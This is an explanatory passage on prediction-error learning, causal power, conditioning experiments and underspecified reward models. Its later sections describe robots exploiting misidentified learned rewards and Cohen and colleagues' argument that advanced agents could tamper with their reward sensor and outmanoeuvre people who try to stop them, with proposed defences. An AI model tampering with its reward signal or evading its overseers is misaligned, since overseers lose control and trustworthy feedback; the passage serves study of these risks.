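The predictions are too low for single causes and too high for the pair. Yuille's variant rule, which learns about a cause only when it appears alone, recovers both strengths under either the additive or the noisy-or model, because the two models give the same probability for a single cause. However, these weights alone don't determine the prediction for the pair. Two weights of 0.5 imply a probability of 1 if the causes add and 0.75 if they combine as a noisy-or.

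The variant also drops the shared error. In a blocking experiment the added bell never appears alone, so the variant cannot explain what happens to it. A constant background causes the same problem, because every other cue then appears together with the background.

### Causal power

The case of one cue and a constant background is also where the psychologist Patricia Cheng challenged the use of ΔP as a measure of causal strength. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argued that people try to estimate a cause's *causal power*, the probability that it would produce the effect if no other cause did. When the light is off, the background already produces reward on 30 per cent of trials. If the light and the background act independently, the light can make a difference only on the other 70 per cent. It raises the reward rate by 50 percentage points, so its power is 0.5/0.7, or about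 0.71. In general,

causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(reward | no cue))

for a cause that makes the outcome more likely. For one that prevents it, the power is −ΔP divided by P(reward | no cue).

ΔP and causal power lead to different predictions in a new setting. Beam (2017), in *Models of human causal learning*, imagines a country where 20 per cent of infants die, and a rare genetic disorder that kills every infant who has it. ΔP for the disorder is 0.8. In a second country, where only 1 per cent of infants die, adding 0.8 to the death rate gives a prediction that 81 per cent of infants with the disorder will die. Most people would expect nearly all of them to die, which is what a causal power of 1 implies.

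Cheng also described cases where a ΔP of zero is uninformative. A doctor tested her for food allergies by scratching her back and putting a different food on each scratch. Every scratch produced hives because she was allergic to the scratching itself, so the test could not show whether any food had an effect. A delta-rule learner with a background input for the scratching would give each food a weight of 0, the same weight it would give a food shown to be harmless. Causal power is undefined here because the formula divides zero by zero.

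With weights of 0.3 and 0.5, the learner still predicts exactly the right reward probability in the setting where it trained, whether the light is on or off. The dispute is over what the 0.5 means on its own. Yuille (2011), in *Augmented Rescorla-Wagner and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replied that the mismatch is "merely an artifact" of how one writes the model. If the background has strength ω₁ and the cue has strength ω₂, the rule learns the weights ω₁ and ω₂(1 − ω₁). Dividing the second weight by one minus the first gives the cue's causal power, unless the background always produces the outcome.

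A learner can also reach causal power directly. Griffiths and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in the prediction error with the noisy-or formula. For one cue and a constant background, the errors then average zero when w₀ = 0.3 and 0.3 + w₁ − 0.3w₁ = 0.8, which gives w₁ = 0.71. To use this rule, the learner must know in advance whether each cue produces or prevents the outcome.

ΔP and causal power both fit the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 perfectly, so the data cannot determine which to use. Their predictions differ only when the background rate changes. ΔP then remains correct if causes add, and causal power remains correct if they combine as a noisy-or. A designer who wants a weight to hold in a new setting must know how the causes combine or collect data at more than one background rate.

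### What people judge

Experiments on human judgment have tried to establish which quantity people report. In the first experiment in *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003), 52 students judged whether various rays made viruses mutate. For each kind of ray, they read 16 laboratory records, eight with exposure and eight without, and then rated how strongly the ray caused mutation from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the conditions.

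| Mutation rate without ray | With ray | ΔP | Causal power | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 45.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 47.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 57.6 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 70.9 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 42.6 |

Ratings rose with causal power across the first four rows, which have the same ΔP, and with ΔP across the fourth, fifth and sixth, which have the same causal power. Another 57 students judged vaccines that might prevent a disease. With ΔP fixed at −0.25, their ratings fell from 72.0 to 21.1 as the disease became more common among unvaccinated rats, which is the pattern causal power predicts.

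Buehner and colleagues suspected that the question was ambiguous. "How strongly does the ray cause mutation?" could refer to the difference the ray makes among the viruses in the study, which is ΔP, or to its effect when nothing else causes mutation, which is causal power. A cluster analysis split the students into two groups. Ratings followed causal power more closely for 33 of the 52 students in the ray task and 23 of the 57 in the vaccine task, and followed ΔP more closely for the rest.

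Their second experiment removed the ambiguity and required participants to remember much less. A single screen showed 72 patients, half of whom had taken an allergy medicine, and marked those who had headaches. If participants thought the medicine caused headaches, they estimated how many of 100 people without headaches would get one after taking it. Three medicines had the same ΔP of 0.5 but causal powers of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the median answers for them were 50, 75 and 100. For two medicines with a ΔP of zero, 47 of the 50 participants who rated both said that neither had any effect.

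Critics were not persuaded. Beam recounts four experiments in which Lober and Shanks held causal power constant and found that ratings still rose with ΔP. Perales and Shanks proposed that the new question leads people to neglect the background rate and report only how often the effect follows the cause. That explanation does not fit every answer in the headache study. One medicine had a causal power of 0.75, and 30 of the 36 patients who took it had headaches. People who neglected the background rate would answer 83, but the median answer was 75.

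Neither ΔP nor causal power explains the last row of the table, where a ray that made no difference received a rating of 42.6. Part of the explanation may be that 16 records are too few for the weights to settle. If the weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and half the records involve exposure, the delta rule gives such a ray an average weight of about 0.21 after 16 records. The ray's weight at first rises along with the background's, and later trials without the ray correct the division between them. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment with the same pattern, in which a cue unrelated to a frequent outcome got a positive rating early on, but the rating fell to about zero within 40 trials.

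Slow learning cannot explain the vaccine ratings, though. Students gave an average rating of 47.8 to a vaccine that made no difference to a disease with a 25 per cent infection rate. Starting from zero, the rule's average weight for that vaccine would be slightly positive, meaning that the vaccine caused the disease. Buehner and colleagues attribute the students' ratings to misperception, since their own estimates of the probabilities implied a small difference in the expected direction. But that difference averaged only about 3 percentage points, which seems too small to produce a rating near 48. A Bayesian estimate of causal power, which Beam compares with the ray ratings, reproduces the high ratings for ineffective rays because a small sample leaves a wide range of powers plausible. If that is right, many of the ratings reflect uncertainty after a few trials and are weak evidence of what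 people would conclude in the limit.

### A reward that depends on a combination

The noisy-or makes the predictions somewhat inaccurate but leaves them in the right order. With other rewards, the least-squares weights can rank the worst option first. Suppose cue A alone earns a reward of 1, cue B alone earns 1, and A and B together earn nothing. The three kinds of trial are equally common, and there is no background input (engineers call such an input a bias term). By symmetry the two weights are equal, and the equation for either one is

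(1 − w) + (0 − 2w) = 0

so w = 1/3. The predictions are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for the pair. The only combination that earns nothing has the highest prediction. The errors are large on every trial, +2/3 for a single cue and −2/3 for the pair, but they cancel for each weight.

More data about the pair does not correct the order. If the pair occurs f times as often as each single cue, the equation becomes (1 − w) + f(0 − 2w) = 0 and

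w = 1/(1 + 2f)

| Frequency of the pair relative to each single cue | Prediction for A or B alone | Prediction for A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 100 | 1/201 | 2/201 |

All the predictions shrink towards zero, but the prediction for the pair is always twice the prediction for either cue alone. No weights could put the three predictions in the right order and also predict a positive reward for each single cue, because the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either. A program that chose the option with the highest prediction would choose the pair every time.

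Adding a background input solves this case. A background weight of 2 and cue weights of −1 fit all three kinds of trial exactly, since three weights are enough for three situations. But the learner then predicts a reward of 2 when neither cue is present. If training also includes unrewarded trials with neither cue, as often as each of the other kinds, no set of weights fits every trial exactly. The least-squares solution is then a background weight of 0.5 and cue weights of 0, which predicts 0.5 on every trial.

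The general remedy is to add a conjunction input that equals 1 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the conjunction then match every expected reward, including zero when neither cue is present. The learning rule is unchanged, and the prediction is still linear in the weights. Yuille showed that adding conjunctions also fixes the failure on noisy-or causes. In the example with two strengths of 0.5, the cue weights become 0.5 each and the conjunction's weight becomes −0.25.

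In a noisy-or each cause acts independently, so the −0.25 isn't evidence that the causes interfere with each other. Novick and Cheng (2004), in *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence*, object to inferring combined causes directly from patterns in the observed events, and work out when such an inference is justified. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting reward, because the weights give the right probability under either reading.

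A linear predictor with enough conjunctions can represent any expected reward that depends on a set of yes-or-no cues. A full set for n cues, including the background, requires 2ⁿ weights, which is 1,024 for ten cues and more than a million for twenty. Yuille conjectured that leaving out conjunctions above a certain size would still give a good approximation. How good it is depends on the reward, because a reward that depends on five cues jointly may have no close approximation in terms of pairs. A conjunction's weight changes only on trials where all its cues occur together, so it keeps its starting value if the training data never include that combination.

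## Inputs that training never separates

Training can also leave weights undetermined when two inputs occur often but always together. The learner then gets evidence about the sum of their weights, but not about how that sum is divided between them.

### Two cues that always appear together

Suppose a light and a bell come on together on every trial, and a reward of 1 always follows. The prediction is w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the light's weight and w₂ is the bell's. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly, such as 1 and 0 or 3 and −2. In the least-squares equations, every entry of the matrix R is 1, so R has no inverse.

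The delta rule still settles on one of these solutions. Give the light a step size α₁ and the bell a step size α₂. The cues share the same error, so their weights change in the ratio α₁ to α₂ on every trial, and learning stops when the weights add up to 1. Each cue therefore receives a fixed share of whatever the starting weights, w₁(0) and w₂(0), failed to predict. For the light,

w₁ = w₁(0) + α₁/(α₁ + α₂) × (1 − w₁(0) − w₂(0))

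and the bell's formula has α₂ on top of the fraction.

| Starting weights (light, bell) | Ratio of step sizes | Final weights | Prediction for the bell alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1:1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 3:1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | any | 1, 0 | 0 |

All three learners predict the reward perfectly whenever the cues appear together, so more training of the same kind would not change them. Their predictions differ only when the bell or the light appears alone.

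### Overshadowing and blocking

Unequal step sizes produce what psychologists call *overshadowing*, which Pavlov described in 1927. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) explains that an animal trained with a conspicuous light and a less conspicuous tone learns much about the light and little about the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner model accounts for this by giving the more conspicuous cue a larger step size.

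A cue that starts with a weight of 1 prevents a second cue presented with it from gaining weight. Leon Kamin demonstrated this effect, called blocking, in rats in 1969. One group first received a noise followed by a foot shock, and then the noise and a light together followed by the same shock. A control group received only the second kind of training. When Kamin presented the light alone, the control group showed a strong fear response and the other group a weak one. The number of pairings of light and shock could not explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups. With equal step sizes, the delta rule gives the light a weight of 0.5 in the control group and 0 in the other.

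Blocking can also be explained without a shared error. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay less attention to a cue when another cue predicts the outcome better. In his model, each cue has its own error, and blocking occurs because the added cue's step size falls. In *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (2001), Pearce and Bouton cite evidence for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has several causes.

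Blocking has also been hard to reproduce. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues report fifteen experiments on mice and rats, none of which produced a reliable effect. Fourteen used procedures adapted from published studies, and the last exactly repeated a successful study, with enough animals for high statistical power. They accept that blocking exists, but suggest that journals' preference for positive results has made it look more robust than it is.

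Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that ten of the experiments used two cues from the same sense, such as two sounds. In newer models, animals treat similar cues partly as a single unit. What they learn about one sound then transfers less well to the pair, which leaves more prediction error, so they learn more about the second sound. In three other experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the test cue, so the blocked animals could not respond much less. That left two unexplained failures, both in mice.

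Soto's explanation has some support, because he and other researchers had published simulations that predicted this before the failures appeared. But Soto knew of no direct test of it, and some earlier studies had found blocking with cues from the same sense. The response to Soto, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, called for experiments to establish when blocking occurs. Regardless of the results, a program that follows the delta rule will show blocking, because the effect follows from the rule's arithmetic.

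### The nearest solution

As the light and bell illustrate, the delta rule converges to the solution nearest the starting weights if every weight has the same step size. A solution is any set of weights that minimizes the average squared error, and the nearest is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes from the start.

The proof needs only the form of the update. Each update adds a multiple of the current input x to the weights, so the total change from the start w(0) to the limit w∞ is a weighted sum of training inputs. Let v be any other solution. Because v and w∞ give the same prediction for every training input, (v − w∞)·x = 0 for each of them. The difference v − w∞ is therefore at right angles to every weighted sum of training inputs, including w∞ − w(0). By Pythagoras' theorem,

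|v − w(0)|² = |v − w∞|² + |w∞ − w(0)|²

so v is further from the start than w∞ is. For the light and bell, the solutions form the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the learner moves from its starting point to the line by the shortest route. With unequal step sizes the same proof works if each squared change is divided by that weight's step size. With noisy rewards and a constant step size, the result describes the average weights.

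The nearest solution depends on how the programmer encodes the cues. Suppose two identical inputs represent the light and one represents the bell. If all three weights start at zero, each ends at 1/3, so the predictor gives 2/3 for the light alone and 1/3 for the bell alone. If the program instead uses one input for the light but records it as 2 instead of 1, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.2. With either encoding, the predictor learns the reward for the pair perfectly.

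Cues that only occasionally occur apart can behave for a long time almost like cues that never do. Suppose a light comes on in every trial and a bell rings in 99 per cent of them, with a reward of 1 when the bell rings and 0 otherwise. The least-squares solution is now unique, with a weight of 0 for the light and 1 for the bell. A learner that starts from zero with a step size of 0.1 brings both weights close to 0.5 within about twenty trials. It then needs about 1,400 more to get halfway from there to the correct weights, because only about 14 of those trials present the light alone.

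### Reward models that fit the same data

The nearest-solution proof does not apply exactly to neural networks, whose predictions are not weighted sums of fixed inputs. But a large network usually has far more weights than its training data can determine, so the starting weights and the training procedure still affect which solution it reaches. Researchers call it *underspecification* when the resulting models perform equally well on new examples of the kind they trained on but differently on other kinds.

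Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks where they knew the intended reward. They recorded many attempts at each task, from skilled to random, and used the intended reward to label the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs. They then trained a network to learn a reward from these comparisons, and trained one robot policy to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the intended one.

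| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The low success rates came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor policy training. In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the intended reward did.

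In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of the distance between them. These two measures change together while the spoon is in front of the face. If the spoon moves past the mouth, the distance starts to grow while the signed difference keeps changing in the same direction, and the learned reward was higher behind the mouth than at it.

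In the reaching task, the speed of the arm's joints correlated slightly with the reward in the recorded attempts, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. This hardly affected the learned reward's accuracy on ordinary attempts, but the trained robot earned a high learned reward by folding its arm and spinning much faster than in any of them. Removing the inputs irrelevant to the intended reward greatly improved the robot's performance.

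Accuracy on held-out pairs predicted these errors poorly. In experiments with noisy labels, some learned rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that had 98.5 per cent accuracy and were trained on less data. Held-out pairs come from the same kinds of attempt as the training pairs, so they rarely include the situations that would expose these errors.

Other failures occurred because the network lacked inputs it needed to represent the intended reward. When Tien and colleagues hid the inputs that described the food, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Similarly, a predictor that receives the same constant input for two payout machines cannot distinguish them.

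A similar confusion can arise in a policy even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. Agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

### What pretraining leaves behind

The reward models used for language models usually start as language models that have already learned to predict large amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then train them further on human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this starting point matters. They pretrained the same language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained each pretrained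 model five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which of several summaries was best.

| Number of summaries | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Same choice by chance |
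|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Models from the same pretraining agreed more often, so the further training had not erased the influence of the starting weights. Each model also scored its own choices higher than the others did. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat a typical summary by an average of 2.2 on its own scores and by 1.7 on the scores of models with different pretraining.

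Base models from different companies can differ by much more than a random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open-weight reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across 27 such positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual success and ability higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about love and relationships lower. One developer had trained a reward model on each base using the same preference data. For the question above, the Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

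The base models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words. To see whether preference data removes it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank at first but stopped changing about a third of the way through training. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to counteract most of it.

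That figure may not hold for other models. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons showed a large gap, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

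Llama and Gemma differ in size, design and vocabulary as well as in their weights, so this comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights less cleanly than the one with random seeds. The test also used one-word answers, which are probably rare in preference data, so training on that data probably does little to constrain their rewards. Because the questions have no agreed answer, the results show that the reward models disagree but not which is further from the intended reward.

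### Ensembles

If reward models make different errors, combining several should cancel some of them out. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five, called *ensembles*, and mainly used the average or median of the five scores. They first had to put the scores on a common scale, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. They used single models and ensembles to pick the best of 64 summaries, or the best of 32 replies from an assistant. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen output beat an ordinary one.

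| Method of choosing | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge had been trained on the same comparisons, so it might have shared some of the models' errors. But a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons also rated the ensembles' choices higher than those of single models.

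An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the ensemble's average score, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Similarly, summaries doubled in length. The members had all extended a pattern from the training data, or a tendency of their own, in the same direction.

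Suppose many learners start with small random weights, drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and train only on the light and bell together. Their predictions for the light alone will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If only the bell actually produces the reward, the correct prediction for the light is 0. Averaging the learners' predictions removes the small differences between them but leaves the error of 0.5. Because the learners agree closely, a designer who uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty could also underestimate it.

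Pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that attach several outputs to one shared network, train a small set of extra weights for each member, or average the weights of several models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on extra weights and weight averaging used members with the same pretraining. Those ensembles lack the variation in pretraining that helped most in the group's experiments.

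### The signal and its source

Training can also fail to separate the intended reward from the reading of the sensor that reports it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this ambiguity could make advanced AI agents dangerous. Cohen illustrated the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both explanations fit every past observation if nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

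A delta-rule learner with one input for each number would split the weight between them, ending at 0.5 each if both weights started at zero. If someone then holds a paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0, the learner predicts 0.5 but receives a reward of 1, so the camera's weight rises. Repeated trials of this kind, mixed with ordinary ones, bring the camera's weight to 1 and the box's weight to 0. The learner comes to rely on the camera alone because the reward is always the number the camera reads. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward signal itself is the goal.

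An agent that reached this conclusion would have a reason to interfere with the camera. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines such *wireheading* as manipulating the process that measures reward, as opposed to exploiting a measure that works as designed but captures the goal badly. In the interview, Cohen listed six assumptions behind the prediction that a sufficiently advanced agent would do this:

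1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box explanation over the camera explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Its available actions include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward.
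6. It can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

Only the assumption about initial bias affects what a passive predictor learns from data in which the box and camera always agree. The other assumptions concern whether an agent would separate the two itself and what it would do afterwards.

The initial bias can be strong. In Cohen's example of a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a computer on Earth that people could tamper with, so the program would have no reason to test the second explanation. The sensor explanation would add much less complexity for an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work. Which explanation real networks would favor is an empirical question, and the inherited preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" suggest that their biases can persist through a lot of training.

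One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that a small change to the sensor explanation could account for this. Reward would be what the camera sees, except when someone presses the "doesn't count" button. Many such exceptions might make the explanation complicated enough for an agent to disregard, and he thought the idea was worth investigating.

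Other proposals aim to stop the agent from running the test. One is to have the agent care only about its next few rewards, so that it has little to gain from an experiment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible explanation predicts. If the box explanation is still plausible, tampering looks unrewarding, and the agent leaves the sensor alone. The paper presents this only as an informal argument. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead has the agent treat rewards as evidence about what is valuable, and restricts its actions so that it has no incentive to tamper.

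The researcher Alex Turner and others have raised a more basic objection, which is that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward. Reward changes the agent's weights during training, and the resulting agent may pursue something else entirely. Cohen answered that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to work out its goal as it goes along, so it must treat some of its observations as evidence about that goal, and it could then interfere with those observations. This answer is convincing for an agent that learns its goals while in use, but much less so for one whose goals stay fixed after training.

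Human evolution offers a possible counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet most people do not consciously aim to do so. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, whereas a learning algorithm could also train an agent on imagined situations. Evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a good model of the world could train an agent for comparable situations in advance. This prediction about future algorithms depends on developers including situations in which the signal and its source differ.

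Direct experimental evidence is still limited. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward for relieving a simulated need, with a provable cap on the total. In both tasks, they relieved the need and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it would have earned more reward. Ordinary training can therefore lead agents to settle for a signal without reasoning about where it comes from. Cohen and colleagues predict a different failure, in which tampering is the best way to get reward.

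## How the weighting of errors selects the mean or another summary

Even with a single input and an accurate signal, a learner can settle on something other than the mean reward. The delta rule finds the mean because it corrects each error in proportion to its size and weights positive and negative errors equally. A rule that lacks one or both features generally converges to a different summary of the same rewards.

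### Where the corrections balance

Write the update as

V ← V + αf(r − V)

where f is a function that turns the prediction error into a correction. The average correction is zero when E[f(r − V)] = 0. For the delta rule, f leaves the error unchanged, so the condition is E[r] − V = 0 and V is the mean.

Suppose the designer wants to minimise the absolute error |r − V| instead of the squared error. The slope of the absolute error has the same size everywhere. The learner therefore raises V by α whenever the reward is above it and lowers V by α whenever the reward is below it, however large the error. The corrections balance when

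P(r > V) = P(r < V)

which makes V the median. If rewards of 1, 2 and 12 are equally likely, the delta rule converges to 5 and the absolute-error rule to 2. Replacing the 12 with 120 would raise the mean to 41 and leave the median at 2.

The median is a poor summary of yes-or-no rewards. The payout machine pays 1 with probability 0.7, so upward corrections outnumber downward ones until V reaches 1. The learner would also predict 1 for a machine that pays 51 per cent of the time or one that pays 99 per cent.

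A learner can also use different step sizes for positive errors (α₊) and negative errors (α₋). If every correction in a given direction has the same size, the balance condition is α₊P(r > V) = α₋P(r < V). A fraction α₊/(α₊ + α₋) of the rewards then lies below V, so V is a *quantile*. If α₊ is three times α₋, for example, V converges to the value that exceeds three-quarters of the rewards.

If the corrections are proportional to the errors, as in the delta rule, the condition becomes

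α₊E[max(r − V, 0)] = α₋E[max(V − r, 0)]

Statisticians call the solution an *expectile*. Equal step sizes give the mean, just as equal step sizes in the quantile rule give the median.

For a reward of 1 paid with probability p, and 0 otherwise, the expectile has a simple formula. A payout raises V by α₊(1 − V) and a failure lowers it by α₋V, so the corrections balance when

α₊p(1 − V) = α₋(1 − p)V

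V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

With p = 0.5 and a step size twice as large for payouts as for failures, V is 2/3. At that prediction, a payout produces an error of 1/3 and a failure an error of −2/3, so the doubled step size for payouts makes the two corrections equal in size. In general, the odds implied by V are the true odds of a payout multiplied by α₊/α₋.

| Probability of payout | Limit, ratio 1:1 | Limit, ratio 2:1 | Limit, ratio 1:2 |
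|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

For independent yes-or-no rewards, the average prediction converges exactly to these values, even with constant step sizes, because the average correction is linear in V. For rewards with more than two values, the average correction is usually not linear, and constant step sizes can add an asymptotic bias.

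Every column of the table ranks the machines correctly, so a program that only had to pick the best one could use any column. The ranking can be wrong when the rewards differ in spread. A learner with a 2:1 ratio values a coin flip between 0 and 1 at 0.67, so it ranks the coin flip above a certain reward of 0.6, even though the coin flip averages only 0.5. A learner with a 1:2 ratio makes the opposite mistake and ranks a certain 0.4 above the coin flip. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning from asymmetric errors converges to an expectile. It uses this result to link such learning to disappointment aversion, an economic theory in which outcomes worse than expected count for more.

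### Unequal step sizes in conditioning

The Rescorla-Wagner model allows different step sizes for trials with and without food. Harris, Andrew and Livesey (2012) report in *The content of compound conditioning* that Rescorla and Wagner assumed the step size was much smaller without food. The model can explain *relative validity*, the finding that animals learn less about a cue when accompanying cues predict the outcome well, only with this assumption.

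Suppose a tone sounds on every trial, accompanied by a light on half the trials and a bell on the other half. In one group of animals, food always follows the light and never the bell. In the other group, food follows each of them half the time. All the weights start at zero, and each trial changes the tone's weight and the accompanying cue's weight by the same amount, so the tone's weight always equals the sum of the other two.

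In the group with informative cues, the tone and light together must predict 1, and the tone and bell together must predict 0. Adding these equations shows that three times the tone's weight equals 1, so the tone's weight ends at 1/3. In the other group, both pairs predict the same value V, and the tone's weight ends at 2V/3. Equal step sizes make V equal to 0.5, so the tone's weight is again 1/3 and the model predicts no difference between the groups. With step sizes in a 2:1 ratio, V is 0.67 and the tone's weight is 0.44, which produces the difference between groups that experimenters find.

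With unequal step sizes, a cue's weight also no longer equals its contingency. For the light that raises the chance of reward from 0.3 to 0.8, a 2:1 ratio gives limits of 0.46 with the light off and 0.89 with it on, so the light's weight is 0.43 instead of 0.5.

Harris and colleagues designed three experiments in which equal and unequal step sizes lead to different predictions. In each, they trained 16 rats for about 40 days with cues A and B presented together, and with B, C and a fourth cue each presented alone. They chose the reward rates so that the rate for C equalled the rate for the pair minus the rate for B. In the last days of training they occasionally presented A alone, which they had not done before, and counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray.

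If strength is proportional to reward rate, A and C should have equal strength. If the step size is larger for rewards, strength rises steeply at low reward rates and then flattens, so B accounts for more than its proportional share of the pair's strength. In the first experiment, a 2:1 ratio of step sizes gives the pair a strength of 1 and B a strength of 0.67. That leaves 0.33 for A, half the strength of C.

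| Experiment | Reward for A and B together | Reward for B | Reward for C | Responses per second to A | Responses per second to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of trials | 50% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 100% of trials | 66% | 33% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | After 30 s on average | 75 s | 50 s | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The rats responded to A about as often as to C in every experiment. Equal learned strengths should produce equal responses however strength relates to responding, so this shows that what the rats learned was linear in the reward rate, though not that their responses were. Finding no difference among 16 rats is weak evidence on its own, so Harris and colleagues also compared exact equality with a range of weaker responses to A. The data favoured equality by odds of between 5 and 16 to 1.

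These results fit the Rescorla-Wagner model only if the two step sizes are equal, but then the model no longer explains relative validity. Equal step sizes also conflict with a 2002 experiment by Rescorla, which found that animals learn more slowly from the absence of food than from its arrival. In the third experiment, every cue ended with food, so the model can explain the effect of delay only by dividing each trial into short moments, most of them without food. But with equal step sizes, those moments would keep the strength of a long cue close to zero.

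Therefore, no single ratio of step sizes fits all the evidence. Harris and colleagues see their results as support for a rival theory by Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon, in which animals estimate reward rates directly and divide them among the cues.

### Many predictions instead of one

Several learners with different ratios of step sizes can together record information that the mean leaves out. Suppose one odour always precedes 4 microlitres of water, and another precedes either 2 or 6 with equal probability. A learner with a 2:1 ratio converges to 4 for the first odour and 4.67 for the second, and a learner with a 1:2 ratio converges to 4 and 3.33. Their predictions average 4 for both odours, but they differ only for the odour whose reward varies. With the full range of ratios, the learners' expectiles determine the whole distribution of rewards.

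Programs that learn this way often perform much better than programs that learn only the mean, and the brain may use a similar method. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, so neuroscientists have long treated their activity as a prediction error. In the standard account, all these neurons compare the reward with the same prediction. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that different neurons use different predictions because they weight positive and negative errors differently.

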